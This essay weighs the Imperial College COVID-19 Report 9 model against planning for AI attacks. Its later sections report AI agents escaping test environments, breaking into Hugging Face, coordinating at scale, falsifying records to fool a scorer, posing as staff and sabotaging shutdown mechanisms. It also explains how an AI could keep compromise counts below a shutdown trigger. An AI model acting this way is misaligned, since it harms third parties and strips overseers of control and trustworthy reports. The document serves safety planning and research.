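The Imperial team adapted a program written for pandemic influenza. Each simulated person lives in a household, and census data determine the mix of ages and household sizes in each area. Many people also have a school or workplace at a realistic commuting distance. An infected person can pass on the virus at home, at school or work, or through random encounters, which are more likely with people who live nearby.

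The modellers assumed twice as many contacts per person in schools as elsewhere, because this reproduced the share of children who had caught influenza in past pandemics. In the resulting simulation, about a third of infections occurred at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community. Surveys of how people mix had found similar patterns.

The threat data were much newer. The modellers set the basic reproduction number, *R*0, at 2.4, based on how fast the epidemic had grown in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. *R*0 is the number of people an average case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. They took the death rate from an analysis of cases in China. Adjusted to Britain's older population, it came to 0.9 per cent of infections, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. They set the number of early infections so that simulated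 deaths matched those recorded by 14 March.

### The plans and their scores

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic and protects the vulnerable while immunity builds up. Suppression pushes the average number of people each case infects below 1, so that the epidemic shrinks, and holds it there until a vaccine arrives. Both combine measures from one list, and the modellers decided beforehand how people would respond to each:

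| Measure | Compliance | Effect on contacts |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days | 70% | 75% fewer outside the home |
| Their households stay at home for 14 days | 50% | 75% fewer in the community, twice as many at home |
| Over-70s keep their distance | 75% | 50% fewer at work, 75% fewer elsewhere outside the home, 25% more at home |
| Everyone keeps their distance | No separate rate | 25% fewer at work, 75% fewer in the community, 25% more at home |
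| All schools and most universities close | No separate rate | 25% more in the community, 50% more at home for students' families |

With *R*0 at 2.4, the main results for Great Britain were:

| Response | Deaths | Peak need for intensive care, compared with capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | Over 30 times |
| Best mitigation (isolation, household quarantine, distancing by over-70s) | About 250,000 | 8 times |
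| Suppression with schools open | 85,000 to 98,000 | About twice |
| Suppression with schools closed as well | 8,700 to 39,000 | Between a quarter and all of it |

Mitigation lasted three months, or four for people over 70. The figures for suppression cover two years, in which distancing and school closures started when weekly intensive-care cases passed a trigger and stopped when cases fell. Death tolls were lowest with the lowest trigger, 60 cases a week.

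Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", because even the best mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals. They stated that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications. This is like comparing the two plans in the shutdown example at the start only by the harm the AI does, and leaving out the 20 points of disruption. Suppression was bound to look good with its own harms left out, so the conclusion holds only for someone who thinks that avoiding overwhelmed hospitals is worth almost any harm that suppression causes.

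The headline figure of 510,000 deaths hardly needed a simulation. In a textbook epidemic where everyone mixes at random, the share *z* of people who eventually catch the virus satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*0 × *z*).

With *R*0 at 2.4, *z* is 88 per cent. If 0.9 per cent of those infected die, a population of 65 million loses about 515,000 people. This is close to the simulation's death toll, partly by luck, since the simulation infected only 81 per cent. But it shows that the toll depended mostly on *R*0 and the death rate, both of which came from China. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues that complex models add little for setting policy, because their extra parameters add uncertainty and few policymakers can follow the models. That is a fair criticism of using a detailed model to estimate total deaths. But the textbook equation has no households or schools, so it cannot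 compare household quarantine with school closures.

### Behaviour fixed in advance

The simulated people make no decisions. If the rules set household compliance with isolation at 70 per cent, it stays at 70 per cent from the first week of the epidemic to its second year. Ferguson and colleagues reported that the relative effectiveness of the policies changed little when they varied *R*0, the death rate or the local trigger, but they did not list compliance among the factors they varied.

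Compliance matters most for suppression, which has a threshold. To bring the number of people each case infects from 2.4 to below 1, the measures must prevent more than 58 per cent of transmission. If *R*0 is really 3.5, they must prevent more than 71 per cent. A population that cuts transmission by 65 per cent would end the epidemic if *R*0 is 2.4 but only slow it if *R*0 is 3.5. As with the shutdown order, planners can't tell how much compliance is enough until they know how strong the threat is.

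The no-action case also assumes that nobody becomes more careful as deaths mount. Ferguson and colleagues called this unlikely and expected "significant spontaneous changes in population behaviour" even without government orders. In the textbook model, if people cut their contacts by a quarter from the start, the share ever infected falls from 88 to 73 per cent, and the share infectious at the peak falls by nearly half, from about 22 to 12 per cent. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, found that a relatively small behavioural response could delay the peak by up to 50 per cent.

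Leaving out voluntary caution makes doing nothing look worse than it would be, and probably mitigation too, since people who hear that hospitals are full may stay at home without an order. This biases the comparison towards suppression, though probably not by enough to change the choice on its own. If caution had halved the peak under mitigation, hospitals would still have needed four times their capacity. People can also tire of restrictions, and leaving that out would make suppression look better in the model than in practice. No government had tried to keep up such disruptive measures for so long, and Ferguson and colleagues said it was unclear how people would respond.

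### What the early data got wrong

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) later re-ran the model in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. They found that it could track British deaths well, but only with an *R*0 of about 3 to 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. They also noted that cases in early March may have been doubling about every three days, whereas the Imperial team had introduced infections into the simulation at a rate that doubled every five days. Over two weeks, doubling every three days multiplies cases by about 25, compared with about 7 for doubling every five days.

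The error about the start was large enough to make the projected totals unreliable. Rice and colleagues set their simulations so that about 15,600 people had died by 9 April. That is more than the 8,700 deaths that *Report 9* projected over two years for its strongest package with the lowest trigger. Making the simulated people more obedient would not have closed this gap, because most of those who died by 9 April were infected before the measures began.

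The higher *R*0 would not have rescued mitigation, which already failed at 2.4 and would have failed by more at 3.5. It did matter for choosing between the suppression packages. With the trigger at 60 cases a week and a capacity of about 5,000 intensive-care beds, Ferguson and colleagues projected these peaks:

| *R*0 | Beds needed with schools open | Beds needed with schools closed |
|---|---|---|
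| 2.0 | 3,300 | 920 |
| 2.2 | 7,600 | 1,100 |
| 2.4 | 11,000 | 1,200 |
| 2.6 | 15,000 | 1,400 |

Planners could have kept schools open if they assumed a reproduction number of 2.0, but not if they assumed 2.2. An error of 0.2 could therefore change the decision about schools, and the estimate was off by at least 0.6. An error of that size would not have changed the choice between mitigation and suppression, because mitigation missed its target by a factor of eight.

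### Varying the inputs

In 2021, computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań measured how much the projections of CovidSim, the public version of the Imperial program, could change if its inputs were slightly wrong. They counted 940 input parameters. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 of them in preliminary tests and kept the 19 that mattered in those tests. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. An algorithm chose each run's 19 values from plausible ranges, testing more values of the inputs that affected the results most.

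Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. One was biological, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two described how people responded to the measures, namely how much social distancing reduced contacts and how long people with symptoms took to isolate.

The model also magnified the uncertainty in its inputs. The inputs' standard deviations averaged about 20 per cent of their means. For projected deaths, the standard deviation was 61 per cent of the mean in the first scenario, about three times the input average, and 39 per cent in the second, about twice the average. This is natural in an epidemic, because a small change in how many people each case infects compounds with every round of infection.

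In the first scenario, which used the strongest package and the lowest trigger, the average projection was almost double the 8,700 deaths in *Report 9*. The researchers also found a small chance of a toll five or six times the report's figure. A minister who saw only the 8,700 figure would not have known that the same model, with equally reasonable inputs, could project many more deaths.

Even this wide spread was too low to cover the deaths that Britain recorded. The second scenario, with an *R*0 of 2.6 and a much higher trigger, came closer but still started too slowly. Estimating the triggers from data did not solve the problem either. Within each scenario, the researchers had fixed *R*0 and the start of the epidemic, the inputs that Rice and colleagues had to change. The finding that three inputs dominate therefore applies only to the 19 that the researchers varied, and a sensitivity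 study can miss the most important error if it lies in an input that is held fixed.

### Getting the same answer twice

The Imperial team did not publish its code at first, and software engineers criticised the version it later released. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) quotes descriptions of it as "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then ran the reworked code independently and confirmed the report's main findings. The University of Cambridge reports that most of his figures differed from the published ones by less than 5 per cent, and that he did not review the epidemiology.

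Reproducing a result in this way means getting the same output from the same program and inputs. This rules out some important failures, such as a typing error in a table or a result that appears on only one computer. Reproducing the result cannot show that 70 per cent of households would isolate, because a program with a wrong compliance rate will reproduce the same wrong answer. The untidy code was a much smaller problem than the inputs. The differences Eglen found were a few per cent, while reasonable changes to 19 inputs nearly doubled the average projection.

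Rice and colleagues went further by comparing the model with recorded deaths. But they had calibrated *R*0 and the starting point to those same deaths, and they acknowledged that changes to other parameters might fit equally well. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem with a different model in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*. Several sets of assumptions produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different estimates of how many people had been infected or were immune.

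A better test is to compare the fitted model with data that were not used to fit it. Rice and colleagues' best fit implied that about 10 per cent of people had caught the virus in the first wave, whereas antibody surveys at the time found about 5 per cent. The surveys may have missed some infections, so the gap does not prove the model wrong. But the gap matters for planning, because the number of people still susceptible determines how large a second wave can be.

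### Scoring a plan that nobody followed

*Report 9* projected what would happen in Britain if the government took certain measures and people responded in certain ways. Britain then adopted a lockdown that, as Rice and colleagues point out, the report had not specifically modelled. The actual death toll therefore can't show whether 510,000 people would have died without any response, or 250,000 under mitigation. Critics who say the half-million deaths never happened and defenders who credit the lockdown with preventing all of them both need an estimate of what people would have done on their own.

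The projection for the strongest suppression package is easier to judge because that package most resembled what Britain did. It did not include a full lockdown that kept people from going to work, so the real measures were stricter. If everything else in the model had been right, fewer people should have died than it projected. More died, which suggests that there was an error in the inputs or that the real measures came later than the simulated ones.

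A dispute about closing schools shows how much a score can depend on the rest of the plan. In the model, adding school closures to the best mitigation package cut the share of deaths it prevented from about half to about 30 per cent, or roughly 100,000 more deaths. Rice and colleagues confirmed the result and explained that closing schools reduces infections among the young during the three months of restrictions, so fewer people are immune when the restrictions end. A second wave follows, and it reaches the elderly once they stop keeping their distance.

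The result assumes that the measures are lifted on schedule and that nothing is done about the second wave. Matt Keeling, an epidemic modeller at Warwick, objected to this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*, and Mark Woolhouse of Edinburgh called the scenario "probably unrealistic". The model also left out vaccines, although postponing infections saves lives if a vaccine arrives in the meantime. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* later used data from 2020 to 2022 to simulate 74 countries with and without closures. Its median estimate for the United Kingdom was a 7 per cent increase in deaths from closures, the largest increase of any country. This agrees in direction with the earlier result, but the effect is far smaller, and it also depends on a simulated scenario that nobody observed.

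### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

Researchers in the United States found a partial solution to the scoring problem. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020. In each round, it asked four to nine teams to model the same four scenarios, which might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less contagious variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 14 rounds the hub published.

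The evaluators first checked whether the scenarios had resembled reality. New variants that the scenarios had not included arrived after an average of 22 weeks, and the evaluators discarded every week after such a variant had caused half of national infections. From the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to the actual vaccination rates and variants, which left 31 per cent of the original combinations of scenario and week. In those, a poor projection was more likely to result from the model than from the scenario's assumptions.

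The individual models were badly overconfident. A 95 per cent interval should contain the real figure 95 per cent of the time, but the typical model's intervals contained it only about 40 per cent of the time. For a combined projection that preserved the disagreements between the models, the share was about 80 per cent. The combined projection still predicted only 24 per cent of the increases in cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and governments most need a warning when these are rising.

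The method also helps to explain particular failures, such as the projections made before the Delta wave in 2021, which missed the wave's timing and size. The scenarios had included a realistic range for the variant's contagiousness, so the likely causes include things that the models themselves had to represent, such as how quickly vaccine protection faded and how people behaved after a quiet early summer. In 43 per cent of comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not give the best projections, which suggests that errors in the scenarios and the models sometimes cancelled out.

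Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the scenarios' assumptions about restrictions such as distancing, so they could not evaluate the part of the scenarios that depended most directly on public behaviour. They also did not test whether the models correctly estimated a policy's effect. A model can forecast hospital admissions accurately and still be wrong about which of two plans would reduce them more.

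### What Report 9 deserves

Some criticism of *Report 9* exaggerates its role. Keeling called it a myth that the Imperial model alone caused the lockdown, since many groups were advising the government. Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* describes criticism of a different Imperial model, which estimated afterwards how well lockdowns had worked. Ferguson and colleagues also never promised that their projections would match the coming months' deaths, and they stated the main uncertainties.

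The Imperial team's central comparison, between mitigation and suppression, holds up fairly well. Mitigation would probably have overwhelmed the hospitals, and the largest known errors in the data made the epidemic look milder than it was. But the low death totals for suppression do not hold up, and a minister who relied on them would have expected too few deaths and prepared too little for failure. The reproductions of the code are not evidence for either judgement, although a spokesperson for the team told the Science Media Centre that the re-run by Rice and colleagues confirmed that its modelling was "robust, reproducible and sound in its conclusions".

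### A virus does not plan

Someone modelling an AI attack would have much less to work with. The Imperial team had a program from earlier influenza research, surveys of who meets whom, records from the 1918 pandemic, and several weeks of data from China and Italy, where the virus had struck first. It still underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. There has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate an equivalent of *R*0, and an attack through global networks might reach every country at once, so no country could learn from another's experience.

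The speed of the threat would matter in the same way. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that hospital figures would lag two to three weeks behind any new measure. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows many times larger while officials wait for those figures. An AI that copies itself could leave even less time. The plan's success would then depend on how early someone noticed the attack, and people building a simulation can easily assume that this would happen earlier than is realistic.

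The largest difference from an AI threat is that a virus does not react to the plan. New variants repeatedly made the American scenarios obsolete, but none arose because the virus had learned what health officials intended to do. *Report 9* could therefore recommend switching restrictions on and off according to intensive-care cases. This rule worked in the model across the whole range of *R*0 because more infections always led to more patients. A similar rule for AI might require a shutdown once a certain number of systems showed signs of compromise. An AI that knew the number could keep the count below it until it was ready, and a model that treated the AI like a virus would not reveal that weakness.

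## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the threat data

The Imperial team could use cases in Wuhan to estimate how fast the virus spread, but people planning for an AI attack had very few real cases to learn from until 2026, when AI agents broke into several organisations' systems. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but planners can compare them with what the exercises had assumed about the threat.

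### What planners knew before

Before 2026, threat data came mainly from capability tests, constructed scenarios and expert judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A planner could use it to judge how elaborate an attack an AI could carry out. But in May 2026 METR called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is weakest for the most capable models. Capability tests also normally involve a single agent, so they provide little evidence of what hundreds could do together.

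Constructed scenarios put a model in an artificial situation to see how it behaves. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes one such experiment by Palisade Research. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 trials. When the researchers stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, sabotage became rarer, though some models still did it. A planner's estimate of how often an AI would resist shutdown therefore depends on the wording of the instructions, just as the escalation rates in the crisis games did.

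Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. In a post of 3 December 2026, OpenAI wrote that more capable models notice signs of an artificial environment and change their behaviour to suit what developers expect, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. This can make tests understate or overstate misbehaviour in real use, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* explains. In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned more about how they would be graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. A planner can't correct for this bias because its size and direction are unknown. The problem seems to be growing, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

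Experts had little evidence to fill the gaps with. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. They drew on four closed-door discussions, interviews, two tabletop exercises and published cases, many of them laboratory experiments. Experts who have all read the same few experiments may share errors, as agents that run on one language model do.

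### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped from these environments and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents took under 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of computers.

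Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents that were taking over part of the company's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly on 21 July.

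OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the danger:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still do not grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to a security test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
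| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline, makes repairs and resumes security tests on 7 July |

The tools therefore raised alarms before the attack, and the failure lay largely in how people interpreted them. A simulation in which every alert leads to a response would not have reproduced this failure. The decision of 27 June is also one of the few real observations of people who could have stopped dangerous agents. It suggests that a shutdown can fail before anyone orders it. It does not measure the compliance rate *c* from the worked example, because nobody had ordered the staff to stop the test.

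For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents for experiments that risked ruining the recruits' own chances of passing the test. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so capability tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

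The first explanation of the agents' motive, which Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, was that they were looking for the answers to their test. Four weeks later, METR judged that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to produce the required answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers. On this account, the agents attacked a company to get past a check that METR understands OpenAI had not included.

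The two readings of the motive lead to different precautions. A developer should guard the answers better if agents want the answers, but removing impossible tasks may help more if they want to deceive the scorer. Investigators needed weeks and more than a thousand transcripts to distinguish the two, and a government under attack would have neither the time nor the transcripts. These agents also broke into a real company because they knew a program would score them, which complicates the usual worry that a model behaves well because it notices the test.

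### Cases that took longer to come out

Hugging Face publicly disclosed its intrusion within a week, but other incidents stayed hidden for much longer. Agents gained access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that emerged after the Hugging Face breach.

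In another case, outside researchers made the incident public. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find, according to Fortune (2026). The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out and stopped the agents. OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That may be a fair reason for a company that wants to publish new lessons, but leaving out repeats means that planners who rely on these disclosures will underestimate how often such incidents happen.

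Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions, and used a flaw in a state website to obtain data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The false tip is the most relevant to planning, because it drew a public authority into the incident. Police who received thousands of such tips during an attack would have fewer people to deal with the attack.

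An incident on 20 October involved Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Google was not running the agents. A research company, Trajectory Labs, had given about 40 agents a deliberately impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics test for AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* relays an account of what followed. Epoch noticed the activity and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, it had received 487 messages and more than 36,000 requests to a test address. The agents also posed as staff members. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one.

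That last detail matters for anyone who hopes to rehearse an AI attack with real AI agents in a simulated world, because agents that recognise the simulation may behave differently in it or leave it. Epoch could not independently confirm which model had been involved and had to rely on what Trajectory Labs told it.

OpenAI described two further cases on 18 November. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite the controls, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In the other case, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. A safety measure may therefore have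 caused the behaviour, and a threat model that assumes every safeguard reduces risk would leave out that possibility.

### Which assumptions held

The exercises had assumed several things that can now be compared with events:

| Assumption in one or more exercises | Evidence from 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders do not know at first who is attacking | OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents nine days after it began | Held |
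| The government learns the attacker's identity within about a week | Australia waited 84 days to hear of the Medicare access | Too optimistic |
| The attacking AI does not communicate with people | Agents sent Epoch hundreds of messages, and some posed as staff | Failed |
| Many copies of an AI can act as one side | About 700 agents joined one attack, with some conflicts | Held in one case |
| The AI seeks power or its own survival | The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test | Not observed there |
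| Operators carry out a shutdown order affecting the public | No such order | Untested |
| The public turns against AI after a disaster | No such disaster | Untested |

The uncertainty about the attacker in RAND's Robot Insurgency was therefore realistic, but it had less severe consequences in this incident than the players feared. Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI identified them. A victim can disconnect an intruder without knowing who it is, which supports preparing measures that work against any attacker. Attribution mattered for stopping the agents at their source, but even after identifying them, OpenAI did not report shutting down all work with the experimental family of models until 23 July, and it found another version running on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own computers, and nobody resisted the order. A search across millions of household devices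 would be much harder.

The delay can also change which plan is better. The worked example of shutdown and hardening assumed that a shutdown starts before the AI has done any harm. Let *d* be the share of the harm *h* that the AI does before the shutdown begins. Operators can prevent only the rest, so the shutdown costs

20 + *h*(1 − *c*(1 − *d*)).

With *h* = 100 and nine in ten operators complying, this is 30 if the shutdown starts at once and 57 if 30 per cent of the harm comes first. The figure for hardening is 50 in both cases. The two plans tie when *d* is about 0.22, and above that hardening is better even with nine in ten operators complying. The agents at Hugging Face gained wide access in 13 hours, while attribution took nine days. If an attack did its damage that quickly and officials delayed the shutdown until they knew who was behind it, *d* would be close to 1.

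The attack bears on the dispute over how many AIs the AI Futures exercise should include. The agents on the board had different tasks, as the exercise's critic had expected, but they still worked together, as its organiser had expected. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. But most faced the same obstacle, the scorer, and agents with conflicting tasks might have had no reason to cooperate. The attack weakened on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR does not know why so many runs ended together, so the decline is not evidence that removing coordinators would stop such a group.

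The exercises were least realistic about who holds the evidence. In Robot Insurgency, the players receive confirmation that AI agents are responsible. In July, Hugging Face had records of the intrusion, OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and the two companies made the connection by comparing their findings. No government agency appears in OpenAI's account of how the connection was made. The European officials who had only the developer's description of FlowGPT's risks were in a more realistic position. An exercise could reproduce the problem by giving each company part of the evidence and a reason to keep it private.

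### What the record leaves out

Developers control much of the evidence about what their agents did. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the two organisations agreed on the questions. METR took no payment other than free use of OpenAI's models, and said that any removal that affected its important conclusions was noted in the report. But the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. It also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what someone planning for a catastrophe would most want to know.

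About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found no sign in their reasoning that they wanted to deceive people. By comparison, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue it began for a report on February and March 2026, lists 44 cases. In none of them did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from its records. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of their reading, and they described those agents as often unreliable.

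Nobody can calculate a rate from such a record. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents showing a loss of control at that company alone. Manifold Security lists 59 public incidents across the industry between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The counts differ partly because they use different definitions and draw on different evidence. Even a consistent count would mix changes in behaviour with changes in detection. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every year and companies disclose half of those they detect. If detection improves from 5 to 20 per cent, the public count rises from 25 to 100 even though the agents behave no worse.

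The denominator is just as uncertain, because it depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, so the 700 attackers were a few per cent of the total at most. Among agents that had already spent hours on the message board, over 90 per cent joined the attack. A modeller could defend either figure as the rate at which agents join an attack, but the two would produce very different simulations. The 700 agents are also not independent observations, because they ran on two models and read one another's messages, and the whole episode is only one observation of how often such an attack starts.

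Most of the well-documented cases also began in developers' tests or training, sometimes with safeguards off. OpenAI argues that the protections on its public products would have detected the July attack as unsafe. If that is right, the incidents overstate the danger from agents that customers use. But they may understate the danger from an AI that conceals its actions until it is ready, since such an AI would not appear in the record. The harm was small, but an agent trying to pass a test had no reason to cut off electricity, and a planner cannot learn from its break-in at a company how much damage a hostile agent could do to a power grid.

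### Warning signs worth measuring

IST's framework adapts a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to warn of missile launches and troop movements. It distinguishes an indicator, a behaviour that would signal approaching loss of control, from an indication, evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues chose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that developers did not intend
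- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to escape human control
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but causes harm elsewhere
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

A scale from 0 to 5 then sorts these signs into warning levels. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes cases with three or more indicators, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions. It began in a controlled test, but the agents acquired resources without permission, coordinated to evade controls, falsified records and harmed another company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who wrote before the attack, took no position on the current level. A planner who used the scale to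 trigger emergency measures would first have to decide whether the level depends on where the behaviour starts or where the harm occurs.

Better data would make the scale more useful. IST's expert working group called for continuous monitoring after release, because one-time tests will miss later changes in behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Current disclosures fall well short of this. In Manifold's list, companies took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and they gave a full account of the root cause for 24 per cent of incidents and the exact model and version for 12 per cent. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and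 whether the developer's remedy would address it.

Some of this may improve. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. It has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators access to internal models and records. These arrangements still depend on the company's cooperation.

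The most useful addition for choosing between plans would be a standard set of times for every incident: when the agent first broke a rule, when a tool raised an alert, when a person understood it, when someone ordered a stop, when the agent stopped, and when the victim found out. Companies would also need to report how many agents they were running and which alerts they chose to ignore. A modeller could then estimate the delay *d* from records instead of inventing it, at least for incidents of this size.

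Planners could also use such records to decide which delay is worth reducing. ITHome reports that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But on 27 June, the people on call had already traced the alert to the agents and saw no need to stop them.

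## Checking a simulation against reality, and choosing a plan when the check is incomplete

Incident records can supply some of a simulation's inputs, such as the delay before a shutdown begins. Even with good inputs, a planner still needs to know whether the simulation ranks the plans correctly. Robert Sargent's standard for validation is that a model's output should be accurate enough for its intended purpose, under the conditions where people intend to use it.

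In the worked example of shutdown and hardening, with a potential harm *h* of 100, the simulation is used to find out whether more than 70 per cent of operators would comply with a shutdown order. If it puts compliance at 90 per cent when the truth is 75, it is off by 15 points but leads to the right plan. An estimate of 72 per cent when the truth is 68 is off by 4 points but leads to the wrong plan, although that plan is only 2 points worse than the right one. *SIRIS* (2026) makes a similar distinction in research on computer systems. It tests whether language models can identify when a simulator's flaw changes a recommendation, and scores those cases separately from cases in which the recommendation stays the same. A critic who finds a flaw in a simulation therefore has to show that fixing it would change the plan.

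### Six checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | How planners could apply it to the shutdown | How a wrong simulation could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Experts find it plausible | Network engineers read the simulated operators' reasons | The operators sound right but decide differently from real ones |
| It fits known data | Simulated compliance matches past drills | Operators treat a real order differently from a drill |
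| Its result survives changes to the inputs | Shutdown still wins with other delays and other wording | The error is in something nobody changed |
| Independently built models agree | A second team's simulation also favours shutdown | Both teams made the same false assumption |
| People do the same task | Real operators respond to the simulated order | They respond differently when their customers lose service |
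| It predicts events nobody has seen yet | The team forecasts compliance before the next real disconnection | That disconnection is much milder than an AI attack |

The order is only a rough guide. Planners would learn more from a careful experiment with real operators than from a correct forecast of an event that anyone could have predicted.

### What researchers usually check

Many published simulations with language-model agents are validated mainly by judging whether their output seems plausible. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, found 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main form of validation. The judges included the researchers themselves, outside experts, paid online workers and,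 in some studies, another language model. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but most ran the simulation only once.

One person classified all 35 studies, so a second reader might have classified a few differently. The field has also grown quickly since the search in March 2025. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year, and finds that validation has not kept up with the field's growth.

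Plausibility is an especially poor test of language models because they write fluently. Larooij and Törnberg point out that untrained people struggle to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing, while statistical comparisons find clear differences, such as longer and politer answers. They also argue that when language models' ratings match those of untrained people, neither are good judges, though some researchers have taken agreement with human raters as evidence that the models judge well.

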